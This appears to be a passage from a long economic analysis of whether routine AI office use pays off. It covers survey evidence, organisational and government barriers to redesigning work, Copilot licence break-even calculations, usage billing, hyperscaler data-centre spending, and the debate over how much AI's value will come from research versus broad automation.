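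Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other organisations. McKinsey presents this as the way to make AI pay, but about five out of six organisations that redesigned their work did not report a large payoff. The sample had 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their work. High performers therefore made up about 16% of the organisations that had redesigned their work and about 2% of those that had not, which means redesign was associated with about seven times the chance of a large payoff.

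Some of the sevenfold difference may have other causes. Profitable companies can better afford to reorganise, and a manager who believes that AI has raised profits is likely to describe the changes as fundamental.

The Census data support the same idea with a much larger sample. Firms that used AI in more functions, let staff use it for more tasks, and invested more in the operations around it tended to report better commercial performance. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in operations were also more likely to have cut jobs, but use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers controlled for those two factors. These are correlations, but they fit the distinction between speeding up individual workers and changing how the organisation works.

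### Why the work is hard to change

Evans wrote in September 2026 that most workers don't spend their time imagining how their job could be done differently. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases, not about what a better document-search program would do. A task that wastes an hour a day for hundreds of people can therefore go unnoticed for years. This is why AI companies send "forward-deployed engineers" to work inside their customers' offices and look for such tasks.

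An employee who spots a task to automate can't do it alone if the task crosses departments. Paying a supplier may require one team to confirm that the goods arrived, a manager to approve the amount, and finance to check the tax and release the money. Each step reads or changes a system of record, the software that holds the official version of a company's data, such as SAP for its accounts. Evans writes that a process worth automating may involve 50 or 500 people, five departments, three systems of record and four regulatory regimes. A clerk with a better idea for paying suppliers can't change how everyone else does it, so the company has to decide to buy a product, which Evans describes as an 18-month sales process.

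Large firms have more of these systems. In the EU, 89% of large firms run enterprise resource planning software, the main kind of system of record, against 41% of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. Dillon and colleagues found the same limit on a smaller scale in the Microsoft trial, where workers cut the time they spent on their own email but not in shared meetings.

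Companies also have to turn an employee's shortcut into an official process before they can rely on it. A firm that hires five graduates a year can manage the applications with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, which by Evans's account hires 3,000–4,000, uses dedicated software. Once many people do a task the same way, and revenue or legal risk depends on it, the company needs audit trails, security, maintenance and somebody accountable for mistakes. An AI prompt that works well for one employee has none of these. Small firms can improvise for longer, which may be one reason small UK firms that have adopted AI more often report using it extensively.

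Fear of liability stops some projects. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks worry about hacks, and about who would pay if a rogue agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies which think they might be liable are stopping. AlixPartners sells help with such projects, so Hornby has reason to stress how hard they are. But Anthropic, which has an interest in making adoption sound easy, also listed resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to go public.

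Companies that want to move carefully usually run pilot projects, which add up slowly. Evans says that roughly half of pilots work, which he considers normal, and he imagines a board asking why the company has run only five or ten when it has hundreds of workflows. A company with 300 workflows that ran ten pilots a year, half of them successful, would need 60 years to cover them all. Later pilots should go faster because they can reuse earlier work, but they would have to go many times faster to matter within a decade.

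Even successful automation can slow people down at first. *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (Cheek, 2026) calls this the "reliability tax", because when a company first uses an agent, staff spend longer checking its output than they would have spent doing the job. Cheek advises companies to push through this period and then let machines make decisions such as price changes and supply routes without a person approving each one. That approach suits decisions a company can reverse the next day much better than it suits refusing someone a disability benefit, and large bureaucracies make many decisions of the latter kind.

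### Goals that nobody can rank

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that much of a bureaucracy's work is balancing goals that have no common scale. They therefore reject the idea that it is a machine for carrying out orders from the top, which AI agents would simply follow more faithfully. In one example they take from the political scientist Herbert Simon, the Work Projects Administration, a US job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and immediate help for the unemployed. In another, the War Production Board weighed the needs of the war against those of civilians. Officials at every level settle such conflicts case by case, adjusting to what neighbouring offices are doing. An optimising program needs a single quantity to maximise, and nobody agrees on one for these decisions.

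Officials also learn from cases the rules didn't foresee, as when an unusual claimant changes how a caseworker understands a policy. Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who found that an algorithm applies its existing categories to such cases, sometimes wrongly and with great confidence.

Farrell and Shalizi argue against writers such as Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who expect AI that matches human ability in every field to weigh trade-offs more consistently than officials do. Those writers could answer that officials can't optimise trade-offs either, but use judgement, which a model can also be asked for. The disagreement is then about whether AI lacks the ability or the authority to make these decisions. Ability should improve with better models, and models already handle unusual cases much better than they used to. But better models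 can't supply authority, because citizens, courts and rival departments want a person who answers for the decision. The point about authority therefore seems the stronger part of Farrell and Shalizi's argument.

This helps explain why AI so often speeds up the writing of documents but not the decisions that depend on them. An AI assistant can write up the case for two options in minutes, but the choice between them still has to wait for a meeting. Even so, departments can draft letters faster, and Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and perhaps automate some completely.

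### Governments

Public bodies have been catching up on access to AI. A 2024 survey described in the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* found that UK government bodies did not yet use AI widely, though 70% were piloting or planning it. Since then, ministries have tested Copilot with tens of thousands of staff, and the health service has announced a rollout to 505,000 staff. In May 2026 the National Audit Office published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, which advises audit committees on overseeing both the planning and the scaling of AI.

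Old computer systems are the most concrete obstacle. An AI agent that settles benefit claims has to read each claimant's record and write its decision back. If the record is in a decades-old system that other software can't reach, a clerk has to copy the information across by hand, which removes most of the saving. In 2025 a committee of MPs found that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk old systems still had no funding for repairs, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Connecting AI to such systems can also expose them to new attacks. Civil Service World's *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* advises managers to check for this risk before they start.

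The UK government plans to move departments onto shared systems for back-office work such as finance, which would give AI tools cleaner data. But the programme has delays of its own. *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits* (Horton, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office sees uncertain commitment from departments, pressure on funding and trouble integrating the systems. Finance teams have standardised their data much further than other parts of government, but *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams* (Global Government Forum) notes that slower functions and departments are holding them back.

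The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 571 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with uses of generative AI growing ninefold. One use may be a chatbot for 20 people or a system for 20,000, so the count shows how widely agencies were experimenting but little about how much work had changed. Agencies told the auditors they struggled to comply with federal policies while keeping up with the technology.

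GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (April 2026) covers AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that one hindrance the auditors found was a lack of policies for collecting lessons from these purchases. An agency that overpays for a tool, or finds that its contract blocks an upgrade, may therefore not warn the next one.

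Governments have good reasons to buy slowly, since they spend public money and must treat bidders fairly, but slow purchasing is a poor fit for a product that changes every few months. The UK's Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation of the Redbox assistant in September 2026, eighteen months after the test ended. A department that waits for such evidence before buying will be judging tools that have since been replaced.

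Governments have also tended to test AI on staff whose output is hard to measure. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no Copilot licences to people in Jobcentres, who deal with the public. There are reasons for caution there, such as sensitive personal data and the harm a wrong answer could do. But a Jobcentre's output is easier to count than a policy team's, so the department tested AI where it was easy to save time but hard to see any extra output.

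### What a lag looks like

Factory electrification is the usual example of a useful technology whose benefits took decades to arrive. Peck mentions it, and the economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920.

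A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and machines stood wherever the shafts could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because the machines could then stand in the order the work required, in a single-storey building that was cheaper to put up. Owners had little reason to pull down old factories that still ran, so the change had to wait for new ones. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

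Adding an AI assistant to an unchanged approval process is like connecting a large electric motor to a factory's old shafts. The assistant saves everyone a little time but doesn't change how the work is organized. The comparison suggests that new firms could gain sooner than old ones, since they have no existing process to replace. Software is cheaper to rebuild than a factory, so there is no reason to expect the change to take forty years, as it did with electricity. But historians chose this example because electricity eventually transformed factories, so it can't show that AI will do the same for offices.

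"The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a second reason for delay. To use a new technology well, a firm has to create new procedures, train people and clean up its data. Statisticians count the hours staff spend on this work but mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than actual productivity, and later grows faster than actual productivity.

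Suppose a firm with 100 staff sells $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 per person. The firm takes five people off their usual work for a year to redesign how it operates. Sales fall to $9.5 million and measured productivity falls by 5%, to $95,000 per person, though the firm now has a better process. The next year all 100 people do their usual work and sell $11 million of services. Measured productivity rises by 16%, to $110,000 per person, but the real improvement on the starting point is 10%.

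Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity would have been about 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017 if this hidden investment related to computers and software had been counted.

### Telling delay from absence

Anyone disappointed by a technology can say its benefits are still coming. That claim is useful only if delayed gains would look different from no gains, which they would in some places.

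| What to look at | If gains are delayed | If there is little to gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that redesigned their work | They do better than others | They do no better | About 16% are high performers, against 2% of others |
| AI use at large firms | It keeps rising | It levels off or falls | From about 30% to 40.7% of US firms between February and October 2026 |
| Share of firms reporting higher profit | It stays flat, then rises | It stays flat | 37%, unchanged in a year |
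| Work that is quick to reorganise | It gains first | It gains no more than other work | Software development has changed most |

The unchanged profit figure is the best evidence against delay as the explanation, since more organisations were scaling AI than a year earlier. Those that had only just begun couldn't have shown much by June 2026, but those already scaling in 2025 had another year to turn it into profit. Still, one flat year is weak evidence. With about 1,700 respondents, sampling error could hide a true rise of two or three percentage points, and an 18-month purchase followed by a redesign takes longer than a year.

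Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Peck. Slok's data show flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins are weak evidence for his claim, because competition may have forced firms to pass the savings on to customers, and firms in the dip of the J-curve pay for redesign before they benefit.

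Slok also thinks that companies outside technology are cutting back on AI. The Census figures suggest otherwise, though they include technology firms, and 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected to spend more on AI over the next year. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large firms' use of AI falling from about 14% to 12%. The chart used the old question about producing goods or services, and the broader measure has risen steadily since.

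National productivity figures show no clear effect from AI yet, but a small one would be hard to see. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found that generative AI saves 1.4% of all working hours. If half of that became extra output over three years, US productivity growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year higher, but yearly growth often moves by more than a full point for other reasons. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, adds that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, probably the largest recent change in what AI can do, are too new to show in the statistics.

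Delay explains small gains more convincingly for some uses of AI than for others. An assistant that saves its users 15 minutes a day will save about the same next year if nothing around it changes, so a firm that has only handed out licences probably already has most of its small gain. Firms that have rebuilt a process may well gain more later, though most can't yet show a large profit from it.

A better test would follow the same organisations over time. McKinsey could keep surveying the 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026. If those who were scaling AI in 2025 report no more effect on profit by 2028 than those who started later, delay will be hard to defend as an explanation. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast a productivity gain by about the start of 2029, so their forecast can be checked then.

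## Whether routine use pays for AI spending

Routine office work can justify what a company spends on AI tools without justifying what the industry spends to build them. A buyer only needs the tool to be worth more than its price, but the companies building data centres need payments from all their customers to cover hundreds of billions of dollars of construction. The claim that routine work "already justifies" AI spending could refer to either kind of spending, and the evidence is much better for spending by buyers.

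### What a licence has to save

Suppose a Copilot licence costs $30 a month and an hour of staff time costs the employer $50. The licence then costs as much as 36 minutes of work:

$30 ÷ $50 per hour = 0.6 hours = 36 minutes a month

The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot saved its users an average of 19 minutes a day per task. Over 20 working days that is 380 minutes, worth about $317. The licence pays for itself if roughly a tenth of that time becomes useful output.

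Both prices are assumptions. The $50 is roughly the hourly cost of an employee who earns $80,000 a year, if pensions and payroll taxes add a quarter to the salary and the employee works 2,000 hours a year. The $30 is Microsoft's list price, but many customers get 20–40% off, according to Foley's (2026) blog post *Microsoft*, from the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft. Smaller businesses can buy a version called Copilot Business for $21. The table shows how many minutes of useful output a month would cover each price.

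| Monthly price | Staff time at $25 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (40% off the list price) | 43 | 22 | 11 |
| $21 (Copilot Business) | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| $30 (list price) | 72 | 36 | 18 |

Even the worst case in the table is under four minutes per working day. The larger uncertainty is how much of the saved time becomes useful output. In the invented example of 32 office workers, an eighth of it showed up in the accounts. At that rate, someone who saves 15 minutes a day earns the employer about $31 a month, which just covers a $30 licence. Someone who saves 10 minutes earns about $21, so the employer loses money on the licence. If workers saved only the 2.5 minutes a day that Microsoft's trial found in time spent reading email, the employer would need to turn 72% of that time into useful output to break even.

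A licence can also pay for itself without anybody noticing. At these prices it costs $360 a year, so an employee who costs $100,000 a year has to become only 0.36% more productive to cover the cost. In their survey of executives, Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" productivity gain as 2.5%, about seven times that. An executive could therefore truthfully report no effect whether or not the firm's licences were paying for themselves.

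#### The Australian Treasury's estimate

The Australian Treasury made a similar calculation for its own staff. It gave Copilot to 218 volunteers for 14 weeks in 2024 as part of the wider government trial. According to its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), a mid-level employee would have to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to higher-value tasks to offset the cost of the licence. That is about 56 minutes a month, more than the 36 in the example above but under three minutes a day.

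The evaluators didn't measure how much time people saved, so they couldn't check whether staff passed the mark of 13 minutes a week. They relied on a survey and case studies, which they thought gave some evidence that Copilot had mostly saved that much time. Before the trial, 85% of participants expected Copilot to speed up their tasks. Afterwards, 49% said it had and 22% disagreed. Of the 49 managers who answered, 59% saw no effect on their team's efficiency and 80% saw none on whether work arrived on time. But a manager wouldn't notice a saving of 13 minutes, which is about 0.6% of a working week.

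One participant had to compare quotes from three suppliers against a set of criteria, which normally took six or seven hours. With Copilot it took less than an hour, including checks. By the Treasury's figure, the time saved on that one job was worth about half a year of the licence. Participants chose which cases to submit, so this is probably near the top of the range, and most of them used Copilot two or three times a week at most. Still, a few suitable jobs a year could justify a licence that an office worker doesn't use in most weeks.

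The Treasury recommended giving priority for licences to staff who can show they are likely to benefit, which can make a large difference. Suppose a company buys 100 licences for $3,000 a month. If 40 people each get $100 of useful output a month and the other 60 get $5 each, the total is $4,300 and the company gains $1,300. If it had bought licences for only those 40, it would have gained $2,800. Nobody knows in advance who the 40 are, but a company can hand out licences widely and take back the unused ones after a few months.

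The evaluators also advised counting the cost of training. Two hours per person costs $100 at the assumed rate, which is more than three months of licence fees. For a company that only gives its staff an office assistant, such staff time may well cost more than the software in the first year.

### When suppliers charge by use

A fixed monthly price suits a tool that answers short questions. An agent doing a long job uses far more computing, and suppliers have started to charge for it separately. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described a move from charging per user to charging per user plus consumption. It had just added usage billing to Cowork, the part of Copilot that does multi-step jobs.

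Microsoft then planned to turn on usage billing by default for Copilot Business from 1 December 2026. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month, and a company's IT supplier can set it to zero, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Assuming a credit costs one cent, a user who reached the limit would add $40 to the $21 licence. The break-even point would rise from 25 to 73 minutes of useful output a month. A person who saves 10 to 15 minutes a day would have to turn between a quarter and a little over a third of that time into output. But someone who uses that many credits has presumably handed whole tasks to Copilot and should be saving more time.

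With usage billing it makes more sense to work out the gain for each job:

gain = (chance of success × time the job takes a person − time spent checking) × hourly staff cost − charge for the run

Suppose an agent correctly completes 80% of reports that would each take a worker two hours. If checking a report takes 30 minutes, the worker's time is worth $50 an hour and each run costs $5, the average gain per report is (0.8 × 2 − 0.5) × $50 − $5 = $50. At a 30% success rate, the gain would be zero. The $5 matters much less here than the success rate or the checking time, which is typical when an agent replaces hours of skilled work.

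Usage charges matter more when the job has little value. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries recorded staff making pictures that nobody would otherwise have wanted. On a fixed licence this wasted only their time, but with usage billing the employer would also pay for each picture. An agent that checks an inbox every ten minutes, whether or not anything has arrived, could run up a large bill for almost no benefit.

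Usage billing shows buyers which jobs cost money. A finance director can compare $400 of agent runs on supplier invoices with the hours the accounts team no longer spends on them, which is much easier than working out whether 5,000 people each got $30 of value last month. Companies also stop paying for people who never use the tool, except through any fixed fees.

### Cost limits and payback

One in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, according to the firm's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*. These costs include tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers measure use. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that respondents described these limits for every kind of AI tool in the survey, not only agents.

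AI bills can rise even as the price per token falls. Michael Chui, a senior fellow at McKinsey, says the number of tokens that complex uses consume has risen faster than the cost per token has fallen. If the price halves but a task takes five times as many tokens because an agent now plans, searches and checks its own work, the task costs two and a half times as much.

It is hard to tell from these answers whether AI is poor value. A company would answer "yes" to a question about cost constraints if it had sensibly stopped at the point where more AI would cost more than it returns. It would also answer "yes" if its finance department had fixed the budget a year ago and wouldn't raise it for a project that clearly pays. Most of McKinsey's respondents expected to spend more on AI the following year, so they don't seem to regret what they have spent.

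McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports the more alarming figure that 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. This shows that companies are bad at forecasting a new kind of cost, but it is little evidence of what they got for the money. McKinsey, which sells cost-management services, also estimates that businesses could cut their AI costs by 20–30% with better management.

Companies seem to be watching these costs more closely. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* cites a survey of specialists who manage technology spending, in which 98% said they now manage AI costs, up from 63% in 2025. They most often complained of trouble seeing the costs, assigning them to departments and working out what the money had bought. AI is also no longer a small expense for many companies. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*,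 28% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation spent more than a tenth of its technology budget on it.

Surveys of payback periods are less encouraging than the licence calculation. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* reports on a June 2026 survey, conducted by the publisher's own research arm, of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. In each industry, 90–100% said their return over the past year was positive, but only 5–10% said the investment had fully paid off, and at least half expected full payback to take five to six years.

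The sample covers three industry groups. If it splits evenly, each group has about 20 executives, and one person is 5% of a group. The executives were also the main decision-makers on AI at their companies, which gives them a reason to call their purchases a success. They may have less reason to exaggerate how long the payback will take, though a distant date gives a project more time before it is judged.

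A licence that a company can cancel either covers its cost each month or doesn't, so it has no six-year payback period. The executives were probably thinking of everything their companies had spent on AI, including the cost of connecting it to old systems, cleaning up data and paying people to redesign the work. A payback period of five to six years means that the spending returns 17–20% of the original outlay each year. That would be a reasonable return on cleaner data, which a company can keep using, but a poor one on software built around a model that something better replaces within months.

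The human resources analyst Josh Bersin thinks many companies never plan for a return. His *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* reports that only about 8% of the more than 200 companies his firm studied were building serious applications with AI. Many others buy it as a kind of employee benefit and hope that individuals will find uses for it. Bersin sells an AI product for human resources departments, so he benefits if companies buy applications instead of general assistants. But his argument fits the finding that companies that redesign their work are more likely to report large profits from AI.

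### What the industry spends

The industry's spending is much larger. For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is about $740 billion, mostly for data centres, chips and other equipment. Of the four, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on such investments.

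In July Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid Copilot users. At $30 a month each, they would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 1.5% of the $740 billion. If every customer had a discount of 20–40%, the total would be $6.5–8.6 billion.

Microsoft 365 had 470 million paying business users in October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). If all of them also bought Copilot at its list price of $30 a month, they would pay $169 billion a year. That upper limit is 23% of what the four companies planned to spend and almost exactly what Microsoft alone planned to spend. Many of these users are front-line workers or live in countries with low wages, so selling Copilot to all of them is unlikely.

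Setting a year's revenue against a year's construction exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years. Microsoft reported that about two thirds of its capital spending between April and June went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Assume that the same is true of all four companies, that processors last five years and that buildings last 20:

- $493 billion of processors costs about $99 billion a year.
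- $247 billion of buildings costs about $12 billion a year.
- The total is about $111 billion a year.

Today's Copilot licences at list price would cover about a tenth of that, before the companies paid for electricity or staff. Covering all of it would take about 308 million licences, which would pay for only one year's construction. If the companies spent the same amount every year, the yearly cost would reach about $555 billion by the fifth year.

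However, licences are a small part of data centre revenue. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show cloud revenue of $63.9 billion for the three months to September. Revenue from Azure, its rented computing service, rose 48% on a year earlier, and search advertising grew 12%. Meta makes its money from advertising and uses AI to choose which adverts and posts people see. Coding tools also bring in money.

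Some of the cloud revenue also comes from routine office work. An insurer that builds its own claims summariser on Azure, or a start-up that sells meeting notes, pays for computing instead of Copilot licences. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell office assistants too. The $10.8 billion is therefore too low as a total for routine use, though nobody outside these companies can say by how much. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would cover less than half of the $111 billion.

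Foley reports that paid Copilot users rose from 20 million to 30 million in a single quarter. At 10 million more per quarter, it would take 11 years to reach all 470 million, so growth would have to speed up for licences to matter much to the total within the life of today's processors. Millward reports that in October Microsoft gave no new user number but said daily use had risen nearly 50% in three months.

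Suppliers could also charge more, but only up to what the tool is worth to buyers. Saving fifteen minutes a day frees 60 hours a year, worth $3,000 at the assumed staff cost. If half of that time became useful output, a buyer could pay $90 a month and still gain substantially. If only an eighth did, the tool would be worth about $31 a month, and a supplier that raised its price much above $30 would lose customers. The slow conversion of saved time into output therefore hurts the industry as well as its customers.

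Bersin expects prices to rise because investors have been paying for much of the experimenting and will eventually want a return. But prices could easily fall if the companies build more data centres than they can fill, since idle, expensive processors would give them good reason to charge less. That would hurt their shareholders and help anyone buying an AI office assistant. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the damage could spread beyond shareholders, because heavy borrowing by technology companies can raise borrowing costs for other businesses.

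So far, routine office work justifies many of the licences that companies have bought, but it falls far short of justifying the construction. The companies doing the building are betting on cloud customers, advertising, software and uses of AI that don't yet earn much, and they may be right.

### Whether routine tasks need the strongest models

Part of the AI industry's spending goes on building ever stronger models, which routine office work may not need. Digital Watch's *Why smaller AI models may be the smarter choice* summarises a blog post by Jovan Kurbalija, who runs an organisation that trains diplomats. He argues that most daily work uses a limited vocabulary and follows familiar patterns, so a small model built for a particular organisation could draft its standard documents, summarise its meetings and sort its requests at lower cost. The organisation would also depend less on a large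 platform that learns how its staff work. Kurbalija would keep the strongest models for complex tasks.

Kurbalija gives no test results, but the trials of Copilot support part of the argument. By late 2024, Copilot was saving civil servants a lot of time on summarising reports. Any model as good as those of 2024 could presumably save as much time today. Models have become much stronger since, but summaries of 2024 quality are still good enough.

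Suppliers are already moving common tasks to cheaper models. Microsoft said in July that its own small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at significantly lower cost. This is Microsoft's own comparison, and the company saves money whenever it uses its model instead of OpenAI's. The most common tasks are also likely to be the easiest. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries now use an automatic setting that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. On a fixed licence, the supplier keeps whatever a cheaper model saves, so a buyer should check from time to time that the answers haven't got worse.

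Some companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. This keeps confidential files inside the company, but the company has to buy and maintain the machines. If a suitable server and its upkeep cost $3,000 a month, that is $3 per user for a company with 1,000 users and $60 per user for a company with 50. The smaller company would do better with a licence.

For an ordinary office worker, the price of the model matters much less than its mistakes. Suppose a cheaper assistant costs $10 a month instead of $30. At $50 an hour, the $20 saved buys 24 minutes of staff time, or a little over a minute per working day. If the cheaper assistant gets slightly more names and dates wrong, correcting them could easily take longer than that. Small models make more sense for high volumes of simple work that nobody reads line by line, such as sorting a million incoming emails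 by subject, because computing is most of the cost of such work.

Long jobs are a better case for strong models. An agent preparing a monthly report might find the right files, pull out figures, reconcile two that disagree, update a spreadsheet, draft the text and send it out. Suppose the job has 20 steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job correctly only 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it correctly 82% of the time. On a one-step task, the difference would be hard to notice. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the gap will usually be smaller, but Claude's success rate on business requests did fall as the jobs got longer.

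The formula for usage billing shows when a stronger model is worth its price. The figures below are again assumptions, including one minute to check the email and half an hour to check the report.

| Job | Model | Charge | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute email | Cheap | $0.01 | 95% | $3.12 |
| Five-minute email | Strong | $0.10 | 97% | $3.11 |
| Two-hour report | Cheap | $0.50 | 60% | $34.50 |
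| Two-hour report | Strong | $5.00 | 80% | $50.00 |

For the email, the choice of model makes no difference. For the report, the strong model costs ten times as much but is still clearly the better buy, because the extra $4.50 saves $20 of staff time. If the cheap model also succeeded 80% of the time, it would be the better buy by $4.50, so the answer changes as cheap models improve. A company can measure its own success rates by giving both models about 50 jobs that its staff have already finished and having someone mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

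## How much growth comes from research

Someone choosing a model for a monthly report can compare charges, success rates and staff time. That method can't estimate the value of faster science, which is the largest benefit AI companies claim their strongest models will bring.

Three company heads have made versions of this claim. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and research is central to three of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a more moderate view in "Three Observations", comparing AI to the transistor, which spread into every part of the economy, but he expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

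Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett replied to all three in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They accept that a system able to do all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same system would be worth much more doing all other work.

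### Erdil and Barnett's argument

Erdil and Barnett note that US output per hour has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with only 0.2 points of this. Public research is a quarter of all research spending, and the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that it accounts for another quarter of total factor productivity growth, or 0.2 points. Private and public research together therefore explain about 0.4 of the 1.9 points. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms explain much of the remaining growth in total factor productivity.

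Erdil and Barnett's second premise is that labour has a much larger weight in output than research does. Economists measure this weight as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for US labour is about 0.6, which they put at roughly five times the figure for research, making the latter about 0.12. They also note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They argue that automating whatever the economy pays most for would produce the most value.

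They test this under the much more generous assumption, made by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in a 2020 paper, that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. The elasticity for research spending is then about 0.3, still only half the figure for labour.

The third premise is that research is harder to automate than it looks. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or long stretches of complex computer use. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have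 taken over a large share of more ordinary jobs.

AI systems that improved their own software could upset this order of events, because they would become better researchers and improve it further. Erdil and Barnett think that this loop would probably stall, because testing an idea takes computing power as well as cleverness. They point to economists' estimates of how easily machines can replace workers in US manufacturing. If cleverness could replace experiments only that easily, and the two mattered equally at the start, unlimited cleverness on a fixed stock of chips would make progress at most about five times faster. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

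The third premise is now the most out of date. In early 2025 models could reason well but struggled to complete long tasks on a computer, which agents now do regularly. Of the eight medical scientists' tasks that Erdil and Barnett ruled out for AI, only about three clearly require physical work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating instruments such as electron microscopes. Planning a study is mostly reading, writing and talking to people. The same progress has put many office jobs within reach of AI too, so research may not have moved up in the order of automation. But a list of tasks from 2025 can't show where research now falls in that order.

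### Office assistants on the same scale

The 0.6 is the weight of all paid labour, including nurses, drivers and cooks, so it doesn't measure the value of routine office work alone. Some of the enthusiasm for drafting tools draws on Erdil and Barnett's argument, but much of the automation they have in mind needs systems that don't exist yet.

Routine office tasks have a much smaller weight. In the worked example that gave a 0.56% gain, those tasks cost 4.5% of output, so their weight is 0.045. The table compares a 10% improvement in each activity.

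| Activity | Weight in output | Extra output from a 10% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All labour | 0.6 | 6% |
| Research, on Bloom and colleagues' assumption | 0.3 | 3% |
| Research, on Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| Routine office tasks | 0.045 | 0.45% |

So by Erdil and Barnett's own figures, research matters nearly three times as much as the work that office assistants do today. Even if routine tasks took up 30% of office workers' time instead of 15%, research would still matter slightly more.

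Equal improvements in research and routine work may not be equally easy to achieve. Today's tools already save perhaps a quarter of the cost of routine tasks for the people who use them, but nobody has a comparable figure for research as a whole. Research also takes years to affect output, while writing emails faster saves time immediately.

### What growth accounting leaves out

One objection to the 0.4 figure is that capital deepening and research are hard to separate. When an airline replaces old aircraft with better ones, statisticians record more capital, but the better aircraft exist because somebody invented them.

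The economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar point in a talk that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published as *AI in Research & Development* (2026). US income per person is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, and people live about 35 years longer. Jones attributes these gains mainly to new ways of doing things. For example, a covered wagon took five or six months to get from Illinois to California, and a jet takes less than five hours, an improvement that adding more wagons could not have achieved.

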